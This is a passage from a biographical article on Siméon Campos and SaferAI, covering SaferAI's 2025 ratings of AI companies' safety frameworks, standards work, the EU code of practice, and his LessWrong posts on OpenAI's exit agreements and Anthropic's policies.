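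The last component is governance. A named manager "owns" each risk and makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer who doesn't make those decisions challenges them, because a manager under pressure to meet a release date is a poor judge of whether to delay the release. The board oversees both, and independent auditors check that the system works. The authors want the company to do most of the planning before the final training run, when commercial pressure is lower and there is still time to build the protections.

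The scheme is only as reliable as the estimates that connect a test score to real damage. The paper proposes getting them from structured surveys of experts, who might say which hacking tasks a model must complete before it raises a criminal group's odds of deploying malware in a large company by ten percentage points. It acknowledges in a footnote that making these connections is still difficult. SaferAI defends the approach by returning to Campos's example of nuclear engineers, adding that their estimates improved because they had to publish their methods and face criticism. That is a fair reason to start making estimates, but it doesn't make the first ones reliable enough to decide whether a company may release a model.

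### The scores in 2025

In the second edition of its ratings, on 17 July 2025, SaferAI scored companies on 65 criteria. It added governance, which it had left out of the first edition because it worried about counting the same strengths twice. TIME reported that no company scored better than "weak". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) then explained the method and reasoning in full. All six authors are from SaferAI, including Campos and Papadatos. The scores for five well-known companies were as follows.

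| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moderate (2.2 out of 5) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Weak | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | Very weak (14%) | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Weak | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 | 18% | 16% |

Anthropic's earlier score is equivalent to 44 percent, so it nominally fell by nine points. TIME attributed part of the fall to a change in Anthropic's RSP. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic removed a commitment to deal with insider threats by the time it had models that capable. Campos called this "very bad process". He called Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information an "egregious failure". Google DeepMind replied that the ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account.

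Google DeepMind had a point. The first edition covered everything a company had published, including research, while the 2025 scores count only its safety policy (its RSP or equivalent). That lowers the score of a company that does a lot of safety research but promises little. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Meta had "leapfrogged" Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high the year before, and some of that shift must come from the new method. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. But SaferAI had reasons for the change. A policy commits a company to future actions, while a research paper may describe something the company did once and never repeated. Stelling and colleagues also took marks off for phrases such as "may consider", because nobody can tell whether a company has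 kept such a promise.

Semafor found support for the ratings in a similar report that the Future of Life Institute released on the same day. The two reports were probably not fully independent, since the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet from that summer, has the same headings as SaferAI's framework and very similar criteria. Such scores can also vary widely. For risk modelling, Meta got 69 percent on that sheet and 41 percent from Stelling and her co-authors, while xAI got 1 percent on the sheet and 31 percent from Stelling's team. New company documents may account for some of the difference, and stricter or looser marking for the rest.

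The later study covers twelve companies. Their median score was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. Mistral no longer appears because it had not published the policy it promised at the 2024 summit in Seoul. The four components of the 2025 framework count equally. One or two researchers scored each company, and two others then reviewed the results. The reasons for all 780 individual scores are public, so readers can challenge specific ones.

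Its results repeat much of Campos's 2023 critique and add figures. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, and none committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. At least half described no executive in charge of risk. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. (The study gives this figure as 51 percent elsewhere, because it uses two different numbers for one of the four components.) The companies could therefore improve a lot without inventing anything, most easily in governance, where other industries have long experience.

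Stelling and her co-authors, who call their benchmark aspirational, checked whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so the percentages don't measure safety. A company could score well with a threshold set far too high. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its policy had committed it to share. The study discloses a conflict of interest in a footnote. SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, and then placed it third with 24 percent. SaferAI had also written the standard used for the scoring, so one would expect a client to do well. At least one score is out of date, since Anthropic replaced its RSP in February 2026.

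### Standards and the European code

Campos's own policy work was mostly on standards. According to the Foresight Institute, he focused on risk management standards for AI, particularly for large language models, at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC. Their committees publish texts agreed on by members without crediting individuals, so his influence on any particular standard is hard to judge. Gealy took over as SaferAI's lead on standards.

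SaferAI also took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets set criteria for risk management, so these policies, which began as voluntary promises, now have legal weight in Europe. A similar California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they break them.

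Manifund lists SaferAI's involvement in the code, in a US government consortium on AI safety, and in an OECD task force for the Hiroshima Process, the G7's effort to agree on conduct for AI developers. None of the accounts credits SaferAI with a particular provision of the code. Stelling and colleagues note that some provisions resemble their own criteria, but both could have come from the same older literature on risk management. Campos's colleagues seem to have done much of this work. Touzet ran the policy outreach, and Papadatos worked on both the AI Act and the Hiroshima Process. Papadatos also wrote an article defending the finished code as a "powerful incentive" toward safer practices, according to the summary in AI Frontiers' *Henry Papadatos*.

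### From executive director to board member

Campos's title varied while he ran SaferAI. He was president and founder in his 2024 Foresight Institute profile, and executive director and founder at the Paris Peace Forum that November. In April 2025 the Singapore Conference on AI listed him as founder and chief executive but described him as executive director in the biography below, so the titles probably all referred to the same job. Semafor still called him chief executive on 18 July 2025.

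By May 2026 his OECD profile called him founder and board member, with no executive title. He therefore probably stopped running SaferAI day to day at some point in those ten months, though the profile doesn't give a date or reason. Other pages were written before the change or have not been updated. Global Call for AI Red Lines' undated *Individual Signatories* list calls him founder and executive director.

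Papadatos was still managing director in May 2026, so he is most likely the person running the organisation now, though his profile doesn't mention taking over from Campos. Campos's profile still lists him as an expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, and he has also advised CeSIA. SaferAI's research no longer depends on him. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) has 29 authors, including Papadatos, Gealy and Murray but not Campos.

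## Public interventions as simeon_c and @Simeon_Cps

In the spring of 2024, while working out the categories SaferAI would use to judge companies' safety plans, Campos wrote a LessWrong post about Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just left OpenAI. The post drew attention well beyond the forum, though it was only a quick take, LessWrong's name for a short, informal post, and took him about ten minutes to write.

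### A reward for not signing

Kokotajlo had written that he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. *OpenAI Exodus*, a round-up of departures by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts his exit on or before 18 April 2024. OpenAI's usual exit papers barred signers from saying such things, so he appeared to have refused to sign and to have given something up as a result.

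Posting as simeon_c, Campos called the refusal "a public service" and asked whether funders of AI safety work could give Kokotajlo money or some social reward. He thought full compensation might be too much to ask, but that even partial compensation would encourage people who left later to refuse as well. He then asked Kokotajlo how much he had given up, and said he might try to raise a substantial fraction of it. Campos later recalled only that he had posted on a Friday morning. The date was probably 3 or 10 May, since Kokotajlo's answer seems to have been public before the press covered the story on Friday 17 May.

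Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but would probably have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. When asked to clarify, he explained that this total included the equity, so he had given up more than five times what the family had left. He added that they were doing fine. He was still under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, but had taken on no new ones because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He did not yet know what he would want to say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a little.

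Commenters then discussed what such agreements should mean for a career in AI safety. One thought that signing one with a major AI company, especially a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company, should disqualify a person from leadership and policy jobs. Another, whom the others called Buck, strongly disagreed about ordinary non-disclosure agreements, which protect particular information. He had signed about three with OpenAI, one just to attend an event. He objected far more to non-disparagement agreements. If such an agreement is also secret, others may take the signer's silence for approval.

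A commenter suggested paying for legal action against OpenAI instead of Campos's plan, since a court victory would protect every former employee, including those who never heard of a fund. It would also avoid rewarding the company for its behaviour.

### The exit agreement and OpenAI's retreat

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, its version of shares. The units vest over time, and people in the technology industry generally regard vested equity as money already earned. On joining, employees agreed to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or lose their units. A general release normally only waives legal claims, but the document OpenAI gave to departing staff went much further.

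Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described the agreement on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Piper wrote that Kokotajlo, for example, had "confirmed publicly" that he had to surrender a huge sum.

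After the article appeared, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, and the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Her sources close to the company understood it as a change.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on Saturday 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, and said that his team had been fixing them for about a month. Altman said former employees who had signed an old agreement could contact him to have it fixed. A commenter in Campos's thread noticed that this offer left out Kokotajlo, who had not signed. By 20 May, a proposed fact-check on X, preserved by Birdwatch Archive, made much the same point and linked to his LessWrong reply.

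Altman also wrote that he had not known about the practice. Piper's second report, on 22 May, cast doubt on this. According to Business Insider, the report included incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity.

OpenAI gave way the next day, promising former employees that it would not cancel their vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to the message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). This wording covered Kokotajlo too. Quartz reported that OpenAI also told the press it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. Some LessWrong users doubted that the release had reached many people, but Piper wrote there that she was confident it had.

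### Whether the thread led to the reporting

Campos was "pretty crazily happy" with the outcome. When someone asked whether anyone had given Kokotajlo money, he didn't mention any payment but pointed to the 85 percent figure, which had gone viral and made Kokotajlo something of a hero on Twitter, and to Piper's reporting, which he believed had pushed OpenAI into returning the units. He thought Piper had probably used parts of the discussion as early hints, and found it plausible that the discussion had prompted her to investigate at all. He asked her to confirm or deny this.

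None of the replies to his comment can be identified as hers. Other readers were unconvinced, and at one point the comment had a net eight votes of disagreement. One grateful commenter, however, described a chain of events in which the quick take led to a safer OpenAI and then to humanity's survival.

The timing fits Campos's theory. One person in the thread had guessed that OpenAI let people cash out vested equity only if they signed, which was the main claim in Piper's story. Her remark that Kokotajlo had confirmed his loss publicly also suggests that she knew of his reply by the time she published.

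But she may have come across the reply when she was already working on the story. In Patrick McKenzie's podcast episode *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, she said she had first heard rumours of a restrictive agreement years earlier, and learned of the threat to vested equity when she began investigating. Her main evidence did not come from the thread. It was the agreement itself, along with emails between departing employees and OpenAI's human resources staff. She particularly credited employees who had insisted on discussing the terms by email when the company wanted to talk by phone. She also had a reason to write that week because Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, had just resigned. In her article, she presented the agreement as the reason former employees were keeping quiet.

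Campos's quick take led Kokotajlo to say how much he had lost, and the figure spread widely. It is unproven whether the quick take also prompted the reporting. OpenAI's reversal was due much more to the leaked documents and the former employees who had kept them.

Later in 2024, Campos objected to an article proposing stricter rules for reporters. Commenting as simeon_c, he argued that nobody exposes powerful organisations by checking quotes with them first. His example was Piper, who had published her conversation with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Someone replied that the most valuable revelations come from insiders who trust a reporter to portray them accurately, a description that fits Piper's OpenAI story fairly well.

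### Distrust of Anthropic

Most of Campos's online criticism of AI companies concerns the gap between what people think a company has promised and what it has written. In a quick take, probably from March 2024, he reread Anthropic's RSP in what he called "hairsplitting mode". At the time, people were arguing over whether the company had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

He found no sentence committing Anthropic to avoid significantly increasing extreme risks. Anthropic did promise not to deploy ASL-3 models until testing found no risk of catastrophe, but on security it promised only "a high standard". He thought model theft was probably the largest risk at that level, so he doubted the difference was accidental. He also thought other commitments were impossible to enforce. One required that testers fail to get information from the model at a level of "sophistication,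 accuracy, usefulness, detail, and frequency" that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse, but the policy defined none of those words. He concluded that readers should take RSPs literally and assume that anything not strictly stated is not a commitment.

One commenter agreed that Anthropic had never explicitly promised to stay behind the frontier, but thought the real complaint was that the company had given people the impression that it would, partly in private conversations before the RSP existed. The commenter called this deception. Reading a company's statements literally can show what it can later be held to, but not whether it misled anyone.

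Campos read OpenAI's May 2024 statement about GPT-4o in the same way. The company said it had "evaluated" the model according to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to an RSP, and he pointed out that the framework required more than evaluation. He thought it reasonably likely that OpenAI had broken the other commitments while saying nothing technically false. He based this suspicion on the wording and had no inside evidence for it.

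His complaint about Anthropic's policy work rests on less public evidence. Between late May and the autumn of 2024, he asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had once worked at Anthropic, how much he knew about the company's policy work. Campos argued that many safety researchers consider policy the most important area but know little about it, and so assume that Anthropic's work is good. He said he had heard from "a surprisingly high number of people" at the organisations he rated most highly that it was mostly unhelpful or worse. He did not name them or say what Anthropic had done.

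Nanda said he had heard only gossip. He was somewhat sad that two of Anthropic's leaders, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had said publicly that it was too early to regulate, if he had understood them correctly. He was also surprised, because he thought they expected powerful AI soon. But policy was not his field, and he wasn't confident in this view. He found it quite plausible that Anthropic's overall effect was harmful. Around the same time, Campos posted a remark by Clark that testing models before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, thought the quotation looked bad but might be out of context.

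Campos made his harshest comment sometime between late 2024 and October 2025. He took the roughly 250 upvotes on an old LessWrong post defending OpenAI as a sign of the "disastrous abilities" of the effective altruism and LessWrong communities at judging character, and thought they were now repeating the mistake with Anthropic. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied that upvotes were the wrong measure, because people had been glad to have the discussion and the top comment, which called OpenAI reckless, had 185 points. Pace had strongly downvoted the post himself. His reply weakens Campos's evidence that the communities misjudged OpenAI, but leaves open whether they trust Anthropic too much now.

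Campos was still willing to work with Anthropic. In late 2024 he offered to help develop a template for documents describing how an AI model should ideally behave, if the company was interested in using one.

### Who should hold the power

In an undated quick take, Campos suggested judging the heads of AI companies less by their ultimate values than by whether they will give up power for something else. He argued that their ultimate values matter mainly if they win the race and have no competitors left, and that until then they can always gain power by giving up some safety. He thought even Altman's ultimate values were mostly good, citing his interest in fusion energy and basic income. He also thought many leaders gladly support safety research that requires no sacrifice, so their choices reveal more when safety would slow them down. Someone replied that good judgement matters too, including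 how well a leader responds to evidence and resists wishful thinking.

Between late 2024 and October 2025, Campos endorsed an idea from Yoshua Bengio out of the same worry about power. Bengio had proposed a single coalition whose members would develop several AGIs in a coordinated way, for instance by training them at the same time on separate computing clusters. A single joint project would avoid a race but leave one group in control of the result, and Campos thought that having several systems would reduce that danger. He wrote that he had "just skimmed" the text, and he did not discuss how members would check on each other or what would happen if one pulled ahead.

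He was less hopeful about cooperation with Russia and China. In another quick take from the spring of 2024, he urged Western democracies to rearm, partly because he saw about a 10 percent chance that AGI would arrive during a global war. He cited the Minsk agreements over eastern Ukraine as a sign that Vladimir Putin would not stop at Ukraine. When a commenter objected that Ukraine had never passed the laws those agreements called for, Campos thanked him and admitted he hadn't known this, but kept his conclusion. He also wanted to explore a deal in which Russia and China would stop rearming, though he had little hope for it.

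He valued quick takes because they let him post while "still partially confused/uncertain". Some were requests for help with his work. In one he asked how to measure whether a company was preventing misuse of its models, and suggested tracking how long it took to close an offending account. He suspected that state-backed users could do a lot of harm before being shut out if the average was more than a day.

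### The hopeful case

Campos's public writing is mostly about what could go wrong, but the Foresight Institute made him a fellow in its Existential Hope programme, which collects positive visions of the future. Allison Duettmann and Beatrice Erkers interviewed him for the institute's podcast about AI governance, the state of language models and the measures needed to steer AI well. The institute quotes him as calling safe AGI "a very promising pathway into a eucatastrophe". J. R. R. Tolkien coined the word for a sudden turn for the better, and here it means an event that greatly improves humanity's prospects. Campos also thought safe AGI could prevent a catastrophe. A Swedish podcast directory dates the 52-minute episode to 16 August 2024, while the institute's *Governing AI for Good* (2025) gives 14 January 2025, possibly the date of a later posting.

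This optimism is compatible with his attacks on AI companies because it is conditional on AI being safe. In 2023 he complained that developers could not show their systems were safe, and he repeated this when criticising Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *TIME* in July 2025. He also posts on X as @Simeon_Cps.
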